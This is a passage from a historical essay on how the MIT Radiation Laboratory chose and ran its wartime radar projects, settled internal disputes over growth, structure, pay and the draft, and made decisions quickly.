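DuBridge wrote in Henney that it was "not the practice of the Laboratory to wait for official requests". Military agencies could sometimes describe exactly what they wanted, but often a group developed a radar before the Army or Navy knew that they needed it, or that anyone could build it. This was mainly a job for the systems groups, which had to follow both the fighting and the latest components. They had to connect problems that officers knew about, such as pilots being unable to find a target through cloud, with advances that designers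 knew about, such as a tube that now worked at a shorter wavelength.

The laboratory learned about the fighting partly from travelers. The physicist Kenneth Bainbridge made a long visit to England as early as 1941 to study British equipment and problems, and many colleagues followed him. Staff who worked with new radar sets in the field also reported problems to the laboratory to guide the next designs.

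Bush defended this way of working in his 1968 foreword to Baxter. He argued that officers were too busy in wartime to think deeply about technical matters, and that the most open-minded of them went to the front if they could. He also argued that civilians who had joined the government only for the war could take chances that permanent officials could not. His best example, the proximity fuze, came from outside the Rad Lab. It was a radio set small enough to fit inside a shell and explode it close to an aircraft, and Bush thought the idea had looked absurd at first. But one success is weak evidence of how many other absurd ideas failed. In his earlier foreword to the same book, Bush admitted to "blocked programs, and futile efforts", but he named none.

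Persuading the services could take what DuBridge called strenuous "selling", especially when their written requirements did not include the device. He gave Aaserud the example of an airborne radar for finding submarines.

A demonstration could persuade the military more effectively than an argument. According to Buderi, an experimental radar set on the destroyer USS *Semmes* guided the ship and three submarines into harbor through heavy fog, showing buoys that the lookouts could not see. The Navy then ordered a production version from Raytheon. Guerlac describes a more alarming demonstration on 25 June 1944, near Malvern in England, where the laboratory had a branch. Officers in camouflage listened to a loudspeaker while a controller used a modified gun-laying radar to direct Typhoon fighter-bombers by radio. When the countdown reached zero, the squadron leader dived straight at the officers.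 The first set with this modification reached Normandy two weeks later.

The laboratory could not always get the military to use its equipment, even after building it. In 1942 Luis Alvarez thought of a long-range radar called Microwave Early Warning. General Electric could not deliver its production sets before early 1945, so the laboratory built five by hand, and these were the only ones available during the war. The head of the Army Air Forces sent one to the Pacific island of Saipan. The local air commander wanted to save it for Iwo Jima, and the Navy thought the existing defenses were good enough, so the set stayed in its crates for months. On the night of 27 November 1944, Japanese raiders flew in below the older radar's coverage. That raid and later ones destroyed eleven B-29 bombers and killed 45 Americans. The new set began full operation on 3 January 1945, after the last Japanese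 bomb had fallen on Saipan. The Air Force's official historians blamed the island's divided command.

### Rabi's question

According to laboratory lore, Rabi would ask how many of the enemy a proposed device would kill. There is no sign that the Steering Committee used this as a formal rule, but it was a good question to put to physicists, who could easily spend a year on a problem because it was interesting. To answer it, they had to explain who would use the device, against what, and why existing equipment was not enough.

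Taken literally, it would have been a poor way to choose projects. Loran helped navigators find their position, and ground-controlled approach helped pilots land. Neither killed anyone directly, but both kept crews and aircraft in service.

Basic research would have done even worse. Work on a magnetron for three-centimeter waves began soon after the first ten-centimeter tubes arrived from Bell Laboratories, and one was running by spring 1941. Nobody could have said then how many Germans it would kill, but some of the laboratory's best radars later used three-centimeter waves. One of them was H2X, which let bombers attack through cloud from November 1943.

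Rabi led the research division, so he cannot have applied his own question too strictly. He also led the research at Columbia University's radiation laboratory, which played a large part in the work on one-centimeter waves. DuBridge wrote that Columbia could do this partly because it was deliberately isolated from the pressure to finish equipment. People could always be moved from research at MIT to an urgent project there, but it was harder to borrow them from a laboratory in New York.

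### From night fighters to submarines

The laboratory's first priority, radar for night fighters, lasted less than a year. Members of the British mission and the Microwave Committee chose it as the most urgent task when they met at Alfred Loomis's laboratory in Tuxedo Park on 28 and 29 September 1940. An experimental set first flew on 10 March 1941, in a B-18 bomber. On 27 March the physicist Edwin McMillan and his team took the set up again with "Taffy" Bowen, a radar scientist from the British mission, and it detected aircraft and ships. Finding submarines was not one of the laboratory's three original projects, but when the plane diverted to the submarine base at New London, Connecticut, the set picked up surfaced submarines three miles away.

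The laboratory switched to submarines gradually, handing on much of the night-fighter work over the next few months. In May it gave a model of the set to Bell Laboratories, which had an Army order to develop and produce it. In June another set went to England for trials. The British receiver was better and the American transmitter more powerful, so engineers combined them into a set that outperformed both originals.

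By then Britain needed help at sea more than in the air. German submarines based in French ports were sinking merchant ships faster than Allied yards could replace them. Aircraft already carried long-wave radar to find submarines, but echoes from sea waves reduced its range. Submarine crews could also pick up its signals and dive before the aircraft arrived.

In July 1941 Denis Robinson came from the Telecommunications Research Establishment, Britain's largest radar laboratory, with instructions to turn the Americans towards anti-submarine radar. The encyclopedia article *Denis M. Robinson* credits him with arguing for it successfully. The AIP catalogue lists him as a representative of the Royal Air Force who held a courtesy appointment at the Rad Lab, so he could speak inside the laboratory for a radar user already at war. DuBridge began to phase out the night-fighter project and give more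 weight to anti-submarine work. By the fall the laboratory had at least five anti-submarine projects, each for a different type of aircraft.

Early in 1942 German submarines began attacking ships along the American coast. In January and February, Army planes without radar flew 8,000 hours and attacked only four submarines. DuBridge made anti-submarine radar the laboratory's highest priority. In February ten B-18 bombers arrived at East Boston Airport to have microwave sets installed immediately. That was eleven months after the flight over New London and seven months after Robinson's arrival.

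The change was probably easier than it sounds. The same experimental set had detected aircraft and submarines on one flight, so the people working on magnetrons, receivers and antennas could continue much as before. DuBridge wrote that keeping component development separate from the design of complete sets allowed some standardization, which saved effort. The systems groups had more to change, because they had to fit the equipment into different aircraft for a different kind of search.

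McMillan's team found the submarines by chance, the British explained why they mattered, and the attacks on American shipping removed any remaining doubt, so the laboratory did not simply foresee the need. DuBridge's part was to demote the project the laboratory was founded for, which he did in stages before and after the United States entered the war. Buderi attributes these decisions to him rather than to a committee.

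### Posts made to fit people

After a long debate about structure, the laboratory reorganized into ten divisions in March 1942. According to Guerlac, DuBridge and the Steering Committee picked the strongest scientists and built the divisions around them. The number of divisions and what each covered therefore depended partly on who was available to lead them.

Guerlac is the earliest firm source for this rule. Hackaday attributes to DuBridge a remark about organization charts that agrees with Guerlac's account, but the remark does not come from DuBridge's essay in Henney, which does not cover how he chose the division heads. The evidence for the practice is therefore stronger than the evidence that DuBridge described it in those words.

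Alvarez's division, for example, was called "Special Systems", a name that could cover almost anything he invented. After Robert Bacher, the head of the receiver division, left in mid-1943, the leaders turned Alvarez's old division into one for beacons, which are radio sets that answer a radar pulse and so mark a position, and put another physicist, Louis Turner, in charge. With a fixed organization chart, they would more likely have kept Special Systems and looked for a new head.

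But not every division depended on one person. The division for ground and ship radar had at least four heads in less than four years, and its work continued under each of them.

The rule also applied mainly to leaders. Ragnar Rollefson, the Wisconsin physicist who had mixed feelings about his group's switch to anti-jamming, had three main assignments during the war. The summary of ETHW's *Oral-History:Ragnar Rollefson* lists a "back of the dish" radar until December 1942, then protection against jamming, and finally airborne early warning, in which an aircraft carried the radar high enough to detect targets far beyond a ship's horizon. Each time, Rollefson moved to the work, and nobody created a division to suit him. The laboratory could not have done that for everyone, because it had more than a thousand scientists and engineers.

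When a lab builds posts around people, important work can wait if no strong leader wants it, and a persuasive scientist can get more resources than his subject deserves. The Rad Lab had some protection against both problems because the Steering Committee set priorities across all the divisions.

### Loran and ground-controlled approach

Alfred Loomis proposed the idea for Loran in October 1940. Two ground stations send synchronized radio pulses, and a navigator measures how much later one arrives than the other. The difference places the ship or aircraft along a curve on the chart. A second pair of stations gives another curve, and the navigator's position is where the two cross. The British already had a system called Gee based on the same principle, but Loomis seems to have thought of his independently.

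The navigation group started in January 1941 under Melville Eastham and first planned to use radio waves that travel along the ground. That summer, its members discovered that lower-frequency waves reflected from the upper atmosphere were steady enough to give accurate positions more than a thousand miles away. By September they had changed the frequency from 30 to 2 megahertz. A Navy blimp carried a receiver over the Atlantic in June 1942, and four stations began regular service on 1 October. By July 1943 the US Coast Guard and the Canadian navy had taken over the system. At the end of the war, 70 stations covered about 30 percent of the Earth's surface.

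Only 73 people worked in the Loran group, less than 2 percent of the laboratory's workforce at its peak. Loran was the laboratory's only major project that did not use microwaves, so the group needed no magnetrons and had little reason to compete with the radar groups for parts. The group later became its own division. Alfred Loomis's position as chairman of the Microwave Committee probably also helped the group stay independent, because few people would have wanted to tell him that Loran was a distraction.

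Ground-controlled approach had a harder start. In August 1941 Alvarez, who was a pilot, watched the experimental gun-laying radar follow an aircraft from the roof of an MIT building. He reasoned that a radar accurate enough to aim a gun at an aircraft could also guide the aircraft to a runway. Other landing systems needed special equipment in the aircraft, and a pilot tired from combat had to interpret the signals. With Alvarez's method, controllers on the ground would interpret the signals instead.

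The first tests failed because the radar sometimes followed the aircraft's reflection in the ground and showed the aircraft below the runway. A cautious committee might reasonably have stopped the project, because a landing system that is wrong without warning is worse than none. Alvarez and Alfred Loomis solved the problem by using three radars. One watched the traffic around the airfield, and two with narrow three-centimeter beams measured the aircraft's height and direction. After a successful trial of a single set in England in 1943, requests came from every theater of war. Crews had made more than 2,000 blind landings by the time the third model appeared.

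Time gave DuBridge nearly all the credit for keeping the project alive, but Alvarez also had help from Alfred Loomis. The magazine's story about the lost bombers may be wrong too. Louis Brown, a historian of radar, tells a similar story about a Microwave Early Warning set on the coast of Devon. On 20 March 1944, trainee operators spotted fourteen lost B-17s far out over the Atlantic. The 140 men on board were preparing to ditch when controllers told them where they were and guided them home. Alvarez had invented both systems, so the magazine could easily have confused them.

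Loran and ground-controlled approach therefore had the same powerful supporter, Alfred Loomis. DuBridge's willingness to back unusual ideas clearly mattered, but these two projects don't show how an equally good idea would have fared if Loomis hadn't known its inventor.

### Who left for Los Alamos

From 1943 the laboratory lost some of its best people to Los Alamos, where J. Robert Oppenheimer was assembling scientists to design the atomic bomb. They included at least three of the laboratory's first ten division heads. Bacher left in the middle of 1943. Bainbridge, who led the division for ground and ship radar, followed him, also in 1943 according to AIP. Alvarez went before the end of the war.

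McMillan went from MIT to the Underwater Sound Laboratory in San Diego and then to Los Alamos (Weiner, 1972, *Edwin McMillan*). *Lee A. DuBridge*, a profile from the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, says that Oppenheimer also asked DuBridge to troubleshoot problems at Los Alamos because of his experience at the Rad Lab.

It is not clear who approved each transfer, or whether DuBridge could have refused. Both laboratories needed experienced physicists, and Los Alamos, with about 1,400 technical staff, was only slightly larger than the Rad Lab. But by the middle of 1943 the Rad Lab could lose a division head more easily than in 1941. It had over a thousand employees by the end of 1942, some with two years' experience of microwaves, while the bomb project was just starting to build its laboratory in 1943.

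The Rad Lab's leaders fought much harder against losing people to the draft than to Los Alamos. In the spring of 1944 the head of the draft in Massachusetts demanded fifty men from the laboratory. Irvin Stewart, who wrote OSRD's administrative history, quotes Compton's protest to the War Department that morale was at "an all-time low". Compton added that nine-tenths of his most effective colleagues' worrying was about the draft. Bush and OSRD intervened, and the laboratory kept the men. A physicist drafted into the infantry stopped doing physics for the war, unlike one who went to Los Alamos, and the laboratory could not easily train a replacement.

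### Projects that came too late

The laboratory's largest project, Cadillac, reached the fleet too late to affect the war. It put a powerful radar in an aircraft and sent the picture to a ship, using the kind of relay that Gerald Tape's team had demonstrated. A committee of the armed services had recommended such a system in June 1942, but other priorities kept the work small. The Navy formally requested the system in February 1944. Organized Japanese suicide attacks began only that October, so they cannot have been the original reason for the project, although the veterans connected them with the Navy's request. The attacks did make the project more urgent.

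The first production Cadillac system arrived in March 1945, thirteen months after the request. In trials it detected an aircraft flying at 500 feet at ranges of 45 to 70 miles, about twice the range of the best shipborne radar. By that summer the project was taking about 20 percent of the technical staff's time, equivalent to about 240 scientists and engineers. Outside purchases for it made up 12 percent of the laboratory's total spending over five years. The design later led to the airborne warning aircraft of the Cold War.

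A bombing radar called Eagle was late for different reasons. Competing projects and doubts about its unusual antenna held it back. The antenna was long and narrow, derived from the one Alvarez had devised for Microwave Early Warning, and its beam was only 0.4 degrees wide, fine enough to pick out city blocks. Eagle came too late for much use in Europe, where crews continued to bomb through cloud with H2X and typically missed by about two miles. In the Pacific, B-29s with Eagle destroyed 95 percent of an oil refinery in one raid in July 1945.

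Radar for automatically aiming an aircraft's guns was almost never used in combat. In its 1946 review, the laboratory blamed designs that were too ambitious, slow testing by overworked military agencies, and changes in air tactics that reduced the need for such radar. The laboratory also blamed NDRC for assigning the radar to one division and the gunsight to another. DuBridge could choose the best person in his laboratory to lead the radar work, but he could not put that person in charge of the gunsight as well.

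### Whether the priorities look good only in hindsight

The usual measures of the laboratory's success don't show whether it chose the right projects. Alfred Loomis's official report estimated that each dollar his division spent on research and development produced more than ten dollars' worth of military equipment. But this only measures how much the services bought, so a radar that arrived after the fighting counts as much as one that helped sink submarines.

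The move to anti-submarine radar is easy to defend on what DuBridge knew at the time, and it did not require him to predict anything unusual. By July 1941 he had a set that could detect submarines, an ally was losing ships faster than it could build them, and a manufacturer already had the night-fighter project.

Results came slowly, and how much radar contributed to them is uncertain. In the first twenty days of March 1943, more than a year after DuBridge gave the work top priority, German submarines sank 95 Allied ships and the Allies destroyed only twelve submarines. In May the Allies destroyed 41, and the German navy withdrew its submarines from the North Atlantic. MIT Lincoln Laboratory says that the Rad Lab's radar turned the tide, and the British naval historian Stephen Roskill also ranked microwave radar above the other new weapons. Bush was more cautious in his 1968 foreword, crediting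 rockets, magnetic detection, homing torpedoes and forward-thrown depth charges with helping the Allies to "squeak through". Long-range aircraft also closed the gap in air cover over the middle of the Atlantic. DuBridge's decision would have been just as sensible if any of these had come later, but people might remember it less well.

The laboratory's treatment of unusual ideas is harder to defend. Work on ground-controlled approach continued after a failed test, while doubts about Eagle's antenna helped to delay that project. Both projects relied on Alvarez's inventions, and both eventually worked. There is no evidence in the record that DuBridge or the committee could reliably tell which doubts to ignore.

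The laboratory also put more effort into equipment than into making sure crews could use it well. Milton White, who headed the airborne division, wrote that radar bombing was "notably inaccurate and much worse than it needed to have been". He blamed poor training and the lack of any system for scoring results in combat. The services were responsible for training, though the laboratory helped. A few more instructors might have improved accuracy in 1944 more than another model of radar would have.

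Cadillac shows how hard it is to judge the priorities fairly. If the project had started in earnest in June 1942 and taken the same thirteen months, the fleet would have had it by the summer of 1943, long before the suicide attacks. But the components were less advanced in 1942, and the engineers would have had to come from other projects, most likely anti-submarine radar.

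## How disagreements were settled

The Rad Lab's leaders had their most important arguments in the months around Pearl Harbor, over how large the laboratory should become and how to divide its work. DuBridge himself settled how to divide the work. The argument about size involved the Microwave Committee, which supervised the laboratory. A later argument, about the draft, went up to the War Department. At least one dispute, about writing books during the war, lasted until Japan surrendered.

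### Whether to grow

Nobody had planned a large laboratory. According to the *Summary Technical Report of the National Defense Research Committee*, to which DuBridge and Guerlac contributed in 1946, the first budget allowed for only fifty people, including mechanics and secretaries. Late in 1940, some people expected to finish the basic research in nine to twelve months and then disband.

The role of industry had been in dispute even before the laboratory opened. According to Wikipedia's *MIT Radiation Laboratory*, Frank Jewett, a member of NDRC, argued in October 1940 for putting the laboratory at Bell Laboratories, while Bush, Alfred Loomis and Edward Bowles wanted it at a university. Bowles was an MIT electrical engineer and the Microwave Committee's secretary. By 16 October, less than three weeks after the British had shown the committee their magnetron at Tuxedo Park, Jewett had joined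 the other three in recommending MIT.

The committee then nearly lost faith in the laboratory's main project, the night-fighter radar. By early February 1941 the experimental set on the MIT roof had detected buildings but no aircraft, and some observers doubted it ever would. On 7 February DuBridge was at a gloomy committee meeting in Washington when news came by telephone that the set had detected a plane. The committee voted its confidence in the project. This was the easiest kind of disagreement to settle, because one test could show who was right.

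After Pearl Harbor, the disagreement was about the laboratory's purpose. Some of the committee's industry members objected to further growth. Alfred Loomis argued that the laboratory should follow its work through until the Army and Navy were using it. DuBridge estimated that this would take about 3,000 people, six times as many as he had. The staff would have to do engineering, small-scale production, installation and training as well as research.

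The objection was reasonable. The industry members came from companies whose business was turning prototypes into products, and the laboratory itself had expected to build a rough working model and leave the rest to a manufacturer. A similar arrangement had worked for the night-fighter radar. The laboratory sent two men to help Bell Laboratories with the production design, and the British and American air forces used the radar extensively. A laboratory of 3,000 would also compete with the companies for engineers and mechanics.

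But few manufacturers had Bell's resources. A new radar needed new tubes, circuits and test equipment, often from subcontractors who had never seen a microwave part. The large radio companies soon had more war work than they could handle, so the laboratory looked for other firms and trained them. A lock manufacturer learned to make waveguide parts, and an automobile company made precision antenna mounts. Philco put one of the laboratory's sets into full production in nine months, but only with a great deal of its help. Most of this happened after the argument, so it supports Loomis's judgment but doesn't prove that the objectors should have known better at the time.

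The committee's stated purpose, at least as NDRC recorded it, did not settle the matter either. The historical chapter of the 1946 report gives the aim as coordinating "research, invention and development", but in the foreword Alfred Loomis quotes it as "research, invention, design and manufacture". The two versions may come from different meetings, but the second supports Loomis's side of the argument much better.

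DuBridge could estimate how many people he needed, but the committee controlled the money. Its industry members were arguing with their own chairman, Alfred Loomis. It is not clear exactly when they gave way, or whether they were persuaded, but they did not hold up hiring for long. By NDRC's figures, the laboratory grew from 450 employees to 1,700 during 1942, and to 2,700 by the end of 1943. It probably reached DuBridge's estimate of 3,000 around the middle of 1944, and exceeded it by almost 900 before the war ended.

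Growth on this scale caused problems besides the expense. Many of the people who joined in 1943 were young and inexperienced or had no technical training, and the senior scientists had to spend much more of their time on administration. Each person in the field also needed an estimated three to five people at home to design and ship what he asked for. The laboratory also turned from research to engineering and production, as the industry members may have feared, and NDRC described 1943 as primarily a year of that change.

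### How to divide the work

The argument over structure began when Taffy Bowen, the British radar scientist who had stayed on after the Tizard mission, proposed splitting the laboratory into three independent units, each building radar for one kind of use. The researchers who worked on components proposed instead organizing the laboratory by the parts of a radar set.

Bowen had no formal authority over the Americans, but they had good reason to listen to him. He had drawn the component diagram for their first radar and told them what it needed to do. In the early days he was also their main source on how crews used radar in combat.

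Under his plan, a unit with its own receiver and antenna specialists could have built a complete set without waiting for anyone else, and if the set failed in an aircraft, everyone would have known which unit was responsible. But specialists were scarce. The first recruits had divided the work on components among seven sections, and splitting each section among three units would have produced 21 small teams in a laboratory with about 450 employees of all kinds.

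The laboratory's recent experience also favored keeping the specialists together. The staff had adapted an aircraft radar for the destroyer *Semmes*, then put a similar set in a truck and tested it on Deer Island, in Boston Harbor. After Pearl Harbor, the station that controlled the harbor entrance asked for the truck and used it day and night, and the Army ordered fifty more sets like it. Under Bowen's plan, the same basic design might have had to pass between independent units twice in a year, and each unit's own specialists would have wanted to do it their way.

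The group leaders debated the two plans for three months. DuBridge then drew up a compromise, which took effect in March 1942. He put related component and research groups in their own divisions. He sorted the systems groups into other divisions by use, such as airborne radar, ground and ship radar, and fire control, each under a single head. Bowen's side got divisions devoted to particular uses, but these divisions still had to get most of their parts elsewhere. The components researchers kept their teams together but had to serve all the systems divisions.

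DuBridge also had to decide how many divisions to create, and his rule was to build them around the available leaders. NDRC's report states this rule in nearly the same words that Hackaday attributes to DuBridge. He helped write the report, so the remark is very likely his.

The same report dates the divisions to 1941, but Guerlac dates them to March 1942. Guerlac's date is more convincing because he describes the debate and how it ended, whereas the report mentions the change only in passing. A three-month debate that ended in March would have begun around December, so someone looking back in 1946 could easily have placed the whole reorganization in 1941.

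Three months was a long time for a laboratory that gained about 100 people a month on average that year. New employees were joining groups whose place in the organization might change within weeks. But urgent work continued while the group leaders argued. In February 1942, the staff equipped the ten B-18 submarine hunters using parts meant for night-fighter radars. The old structure evidently worked well enough to keep a little longer, so DuBridge could let the argument continue.

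### What the compromise was like to work in

Guerlac judged that the new structure forced people to cooperate, which caused both friction and learning. The friction arose because a project engineer was responsible for a whole radar, but the people who designed its receiver and antenna answered to other division heads. He belonged to a systems group, which worked out with officers what a new radar should do, wrote the technical requirements with the help of specialists, and asked the component groups for the parts. He then had to make the parts work together, test the finished set, and follow it through production into the field.

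The laboratory had about twenty systems projects in mid-1942 and nearly fifty by the end of the year, and all of them depended on the component groups. NDRC wrote that project engineers had full authority to take whatever steps their task required, but that cannot have been literally true when two of them wanted the same receiver specialist in the same week. The Steering Committee could rank the projects, though a project engineer near the bottom of the list still had to wait or persuade a colleague.

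People also learned things under this arrangement that they would not have learned in separate units. Component groups heard how their parts behaved in aircraft, on ships and on the ground, and could use what they learned from one radar set to improve the next. Sometimes they started a project themselves, because a more powerful tube or a better circuit made a new kind of radar possible. NDRC counted this exchange among the main reasons for the laboratory's success. Guerlac's verdict is more believable because it includes the friction, but neither verdict shows that Bowen's plan would have done worse, since nobody tried it at the Rad Lab.

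Informal habits from the first year probably made the compromise easier to live with. People had moved freely between sections to help one another, and had sometimes done useful work on problems that belonged to someone else. Many of the new division heads and group leaders had worked together that way. The hundreds of people who joined later in 1942 had not, and they were more likely to take the boundaries seriously.

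### Unequal pay

The laboratory based the pay of people on leave from universities on their university salaries, while recruits from industry could earn more, so two people doing similar work could be paid quite different amounts. By 1942 the differences were so large that administrators feared morale would collapse, and a change in the pay system that year allowed merit raises for selected employees.

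The official account is much more favorable. NDRC called the salaries fair and impartial, and credited the laboratory's spirit to Wheeler Loomis's handling of personnel more than to anything else. But the pay rules it described help explain how the trouble arose. The laboratory set no fixed salary for any post. Pay depended on a person's experience, how much the people who worked closely with him valued him and, if he was on leave, what he had earned before.

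These rules let DuBridge give a physicist a larger job, or take one away, without negotiating his salary. That must have been useful in March 1942, when he was creating all the divisions at once. But the rules also allowed a group leader to earn less than somebody in his group. A fixed pay scale for each post would have prevented this, though it would also have made people more reluctant to give up a senior post.

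Merit increases were a compromise between the two systems. They let the laboratory raise the pay of badly underpaid staff without cutting anyone else's salary or fixing a rate for every job. But someone had to judge who deserved more, which could easily have caused new complaints. It is unclear who approved the change, how long people had been complaining, or what it cost. Wheeler Loomis was responsible for personnel, but MIT employed the staff and the government reimbursed their salaries, so he probably could not have made the change alone.

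### The fifty men

The laboratory had even less control over the draft. When the Massachusetts draft director demanded fifty men in the spring of 1944, Compton protested to Robert Patterson, the Undersecretary of War.

The laboratory had around 3,000 people, but the loss of fifty would have fallen mainly on the young scientists who knew the most about microwaves. If all fifty had been scientists and engineers aged 25 or younger, the laboratory would have lost about one in six of that group. The demand also came just as the laboratory was rushing to supply radar for the invasion of France.

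Compton's letter gives only one side of the argument. The draft official had to find soldiers, and someone else would have to go in place of each physicist he excused. He also had no easy way to check whether a particular 24-year-old was essential to secret work, and every employer could be expected to say its own people were.

Bush settled the dispute between DuBridge and the draft official by intervening to keep the men. Bush answered directly to the President, who did not interfere with OSRD's work, according to Bush's 1968 foreword to Baxter. That gave the laboratory a much more powerful advocate than most employers had. The main harm was the time senior people lost and the worry they went through, which Compton described in his protest. The outcome helped the scientists in particular. The draft had already taken many of the laboratory's male technicians, draftsmen and mechanics, and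 the laboratory trained women to do many of their jobs.

### How far there was a procedure

The reorganization suggests a simple procedure in which the people affected argue for a limited time and one person decides. Bush believed in having one person decide. Wagen, in *Book Review*, quotes him as writing that an organization should never have "any doubt as to where authority for making decisions resides", or any doubt that decisions will come promptly.

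The other disputes fit this procedure less well. Alfred Loomis was the obvious leader on expansion, but he needed the committee's support for the budget, and the debate may have been confined to a fairly small number of senior people. The laboratory's staff had no part in deciding the draft dispute, which ended only after pressure from Washington. Too little is known about the pay dispute to say whether it was widely discussed. The procedure therefore describes how DuBridge handled one large internal question, rather than a rule the laboratory always followed.

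There is also no sign that anyone set a time limit for the debate about structure. It lasted three months, a short time in the life of the laboratory, but DuBridge may simply have needed that long to find a plan most people would accept. The leaders did set firm dates for technical work. On 16 December 1940, for example, they agreed to have a radar working on the roof by 6 January, in a B-18 by 1 February and in a faster aircraft by 1 March. They met the first date with two days to spare, but the B-18 did not fly with its radar until 10 March. To meet dates like these, people had to stop discussing designs and try one, which sometimes ended the disagreement.

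Once the divisions existed, the Steering Committee made decisions easier to carry out. NDRC compared the committee to a cabinet and listed the associate heads of the divisions among its members, which partly explains its size. A division head who had lost an argument could still stall, but he could not claim he hadn't been told what the committee wanted, and he would have to face the others again the following week.

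### The dispute about the books

The clearest failure to settle an argument came late in the war, over a planned series of technical books recording what the laboratory had learned about microwaves. Wikipedia's *MIT Radiation Laboratory Series* describes how, in December 1944, staff members confronted Rabi over writing books while men were still fighting. Rabi left for Los Alamos for a time, and the opposition ended only when Japan surrendered.

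There were strong arguments for and against starting the books during the war. German forces had just attacked in the Ardennes, and the laboratory, which had turned its attention to the Pacific, had to put more effort into Europe again. An engineer who spent a month on a chapter about receivers lost a month of work on equipment that a crew might need by spring. But the people who understood the work would leave as soon as the war was over. The laboratory closed less than five months after the fighting stopped, and the finished series ran to 27 volumes and an index. If nobody had started before August 1945, much of what the staff knew might never have been written down.

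The usual remedies did not settle the dispute over the books. No test could compare the value of a book with that of a radar set, and more discussion was unlikely to persuade anyone who thought the whole project was wrong in wartime. The books went ahead, but for about eight months nobody managed to persuade the opponents or make them drop the subject. DuBridge could have ordered people to write, but they would probably have resented it and written slowly and badly.

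There is too little evidence to conclude that Rabi resigned in protest. Los Alamos wanted his advice for its own reasons, and he was away only temporarily. No account of the other disputes mentions a resignation either. Bowen stayed at the laboratory until at least late 1942, months after DuBridge had rejected half of his plan, and the industry members are not known to have quit the Microwave Committee in protest.

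This is good evidence that the senior people could lose an argument and keep working together, but weaker evidence about everyone else. A young physicist who quit over his pay or his division risked being drafted, and few people wanted to leave war work because of a disagreement about organization. Some may have stayed and kept quiet, and the records of a debate among group leaders would not show their disagreement.

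## Why decisions stayed fast, and how much the governance explains

The Army tested an experimental gun-laying radar, carried in a truck, during the winter of 1941–42, while the laboratory's group leaders were arguing about divisions. On 2 April 1942 it ordered 1,256 sets of the production version, ten months after the laboratory had first shown that the idea worked. The laboratory could move this quickly because few outsiders had to approve its technical choices and because MIT managed its buildings and accounts. But it also had the British magnetron, plenty of money, a common enemy and many of the country's best physicists. These would have helped almost any organization. Governance probably explains how quickly the laboratory used these advantages better than it explains its overall success.

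### From the roof to an order for 1,256 sets

The physicists held their first group meeting on 11 November 1940. On 4 January 1941, 54 days later, their rooftop radar picked up the Boston skyline. It used separate antennas for sending and receiving, which would not work in an aircraft. A single antenna required a switch that protected the delicate receiver from the outgoing pulse and then, within microseconds, let in the faint echo. Jim Lawson, one of the few recruits with a background in amateur radio, had a workable switch by 10 January. DuBridge telegraphed Washington that they had "succeeded with one eye".

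The gun-laying radar was harder, because it had to follow a moving aircraft without an operator's help. Its beam circled slightly off the antenna's axis, so the echo grew and faded unless the antenna pointed straight at the aircraft. Motors turned the antenna until the echo was steady.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| May 1941 | Officers of the Army's Coast Artillery Board visit and show strong interest |
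| 31 May 1941 | The laboratory demonstrates automatic tracking on the roof |
| June 1941 | DuBridge approves the purchase of a truck |
| September 1941 | The team has mounted a four-foot dish on an aircraft gun turret |
| Late November 1941 | The truck goes to Fort Hancock, New Jersey, for first trials |
| February 1942 | Formal trials begin at Fort Monroe, Virginia |
| 2 April 1942 | The Army Signal Corps orders 1,256 sets |
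| Early 1944 | Sets reach Army units in the field |

DuBridge approved the truck before anyone had ordered a radar to put in it. The laboratory intended it for experiments, but the trials persuaded the Army that it was a weapon. In more than sixty tracking runs, the radar's typical error was about twenty yards in distance and less than one mil in angle (one mil is about one yard at a range of a thousand yards). The team connected the radar to an electronic gun director from Bell Laboratories, a computer that predicted where the target would be when the shell arrived. With this setup, the guns shot down towed targets with as few as eight rounds.

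Quick decisions in Cambridge did little to shorten the time the factories needed. According to *SCR-584 radar*, an encyclopedia article on the production version, the Army planned to introduce the radar in late 1943, but delays held it back until early 1944. Nearly two years therefore passed between the order and the first use in the field, about twice as long as between the demonstration and the order.

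The gun-laying radar was also one of the laboratory's best projects, so its timetable is not typical. Russell O'Neal's redesigned set moved at a similar pace, and Goldstein recorded that it reached production within a year. Eagle, the bombing radar with the doubtful antenna, moved more slowly.

### What the laboratory did not have to ask for

NDRC decided quickly. Gross and Sampat (2022), in *The World War II Crisis Innovation Model*, describe the usual route for a new research contract. An NDRC section wrote a basic proposal covering the plan of work, possible contractors, cost and duration. The committee voted on it at a weekly meeting, and Bush made the final decision. Urgent requests could go straight to Bush, who could approve them on the spot. Contractors then usually started work on a letter of intent, weeks or months before the two sides signed a contract. The Rad Lab's first three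 months followed this pattern.

The contracts also let the laboratory choose its methods. A contractor agreed to study a stated problem and report by a certain date, rather than to deliver a particular device. Bush called this "giving a man his head", though he added that the two sides could still agree on objectives. Radar for antiaircraft guns was one of the laboratory's three original projects, so DuBridge probably needed no new agreement before he bought the truck. If the contract had specified a device, he might have had to renegotiate every time the design changed.

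OSRD paid the full cost of the work, including a share of MIT's overhead, so nobody had to estimate a fixed price for equipment that did not yet exist. Gross and Sampat write that OSRD made even reimbursing expenses easy. Compton's complaints about slow government accountants are consistent with this, because MIT had to wait for its money while the laboratory kept buying parts. A poorer host might have had to stop buying them.

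Ownership of inventions could also have caused delay. Several companies refused to sign NDRC's first contracts because the government alone would decide who got the patents, and NDRC had to negotiate a longer clause. The Rad Lab's contract kept the original short clause, which gave the government ownership. The scientists had less to bargain over than a company that had spent years and its own money on similar inventions.

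MIT's Division of Industrial Cooperation looked after buildings, security and accounts, so DuBridge did not have to run a construction program as well as a laboratory. The laboratory grew from about 10,000 square feet to more than 400,000, and MIT did not always keep ahead of the growth. Early in 1942 the staff worked in five separate places, which made their work harder to coordinate. The armed services supplied the aircraft for tests. By the end of the war, the Navy kept 35 aircraft and 138 people for this purpose, and the Army 60 aircraft and 166 people.

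The Research Construction Company built small numbers of devices by hand to fill the gap between a working model and factory production. Military research groups thought their job was over once they had demonstrated a device, while the purchasing agencies objected to buying equipment that nobody had standardized. From 1943 to 1945, such rush orders supplied the Army and Navy with over $30 million worth of equipment and accounted for 22 percent of the money NDRC's radar division allotted. This was expensive, and the equipment often went out before anyone had tested it thoroughly, so the laboratory had to send scientists along to make it work.

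The laboratory's groups could act on most technical questions without waiting for the Steering Committee, and they could ask one another for help because they shared information freely. The physicist Ivan Getting and his team built the gun-laying truck in an old hangar. The summary of ETHW's *Oral-History:Louis F. Moose*, an interview with an engineer who joined the magnetron group in May 1941, also mentions the laboratory's informal structure. But Moose worked on components near the start, when informality was easiest, and a project engineer who needed parts from three divisions in 1944 may have remembered more procedure.

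### Whether administrators gained control

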